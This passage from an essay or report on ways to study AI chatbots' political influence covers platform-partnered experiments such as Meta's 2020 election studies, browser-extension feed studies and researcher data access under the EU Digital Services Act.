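Companies can avoid most of these difficulties because they already control what users see. The best example is a set of experiments that Meta ran with outside academics around the 2020 US election, including the one on political ads. Participants agreed to join a study and let the company change their feeds. The advertising experiment tested the effect of removing ads. Removing ads is easier to justify than adding hidden persuasion, because nobody receives a message that the campaigns would not have sent anyway. It also measures the effect of persuasion that is already taking place.

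An AI company could do the same for chatbots. With users' consent, it could give a random half of a large group a version that stays strictly neutral on politics, leave the other half with the ordinary version, and compare the two groups' opinions after several months. This would estimate how much an ordinary assistant influences its users, though it would not show what a malicious operator could achieve.

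Researchers who work with a platform give up some independence. In the 2020 project, the academics had the final say over the content of their papers, and the teams registered their plans in advance. But Meta's employees handled the raw data, and the company had to agree to the project. Michael Wagner, whom the project engaged as an outside observer, judged the research trustworthy but warned that the arrangement, which he called "independence by permission", was not a good model for future work.

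A platform also controls the baseline against which researchers measure an effect. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) found that Meta's emergency changes to its ordinary feed around the election reduced the amount of untrustworthy news. One of the experiments compared that ordinary feed with posts in chronological order. The comparison was fair for those months, but it could not show how the feed affects people without the emergency measures. Using a neutral chatbot as a baseline would pose the same problem if the company made its ordinary version more careful before an election.

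AI companies have begun similar collaborations on other subjects. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week experiment in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT. The experiment varied how ChatGPT spoke and what participants discussed with it. It measured loneliness and emotional dependence rather than persuasion, but researchers could use the same arrangement to record political opinions.

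Researchers can keep more control by changing what volunteers see on their own computers. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that rearranged people's feeds on X without the company's involvement. For ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, it showed some of 1,256 consenting participants more posts expressing hostility towards the other party and others fewer. Their feelings towards that party moved by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. An extension could also edit a chatbot's answers, but only for volunteers who use the chatbot in a browser. The company could also break the extension by changing its website.

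### Access to data under the Digital Services Act

In the EU, researchers don't have to rely entirely on companies' goodwill. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to give researchers data for studying systemic risks. These risks include harm to elections and public debate. The Act provides two kinds of access:

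| | Public data | Internal data |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers can study | Material that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts | Data that only the company holds, such as who saw a post |
| Who decides | The company, under the European Commission's supervision | A national regulator, which vets the researchers and their project |
| What the company can do | Refuse researchers who do not meet the conditions | Ask the regulator to change the request to protect security or trade secrets |

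Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data. Those seeking internal data must also belong to a research organization and publish their results free of charge. They choose the question and the analysis, and the company cannot veto publication, so they are more independent than Meta's partners were in 2020.

Access has been harder to get in practice. Vetted researchers could apply for internal data only from late October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. That same month, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. No published study appears to have used vetted access to measure AI persuasion.

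The Act gives researchers a right to see records but not to run experiments, so they still need a natural experiment or some other fair comparison. They could ask a company for the results of tests it has already run on its users, since these tests often assign people to versions of a product at random.

It is also uncertain how far the Act covers chatbots. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well over the Act's threshold. But the duties apply only after the Commission designates a service, and designating ChatGPT as a search engine might not cover conversations in which it doesn't search and so gives users no list of sources to check.
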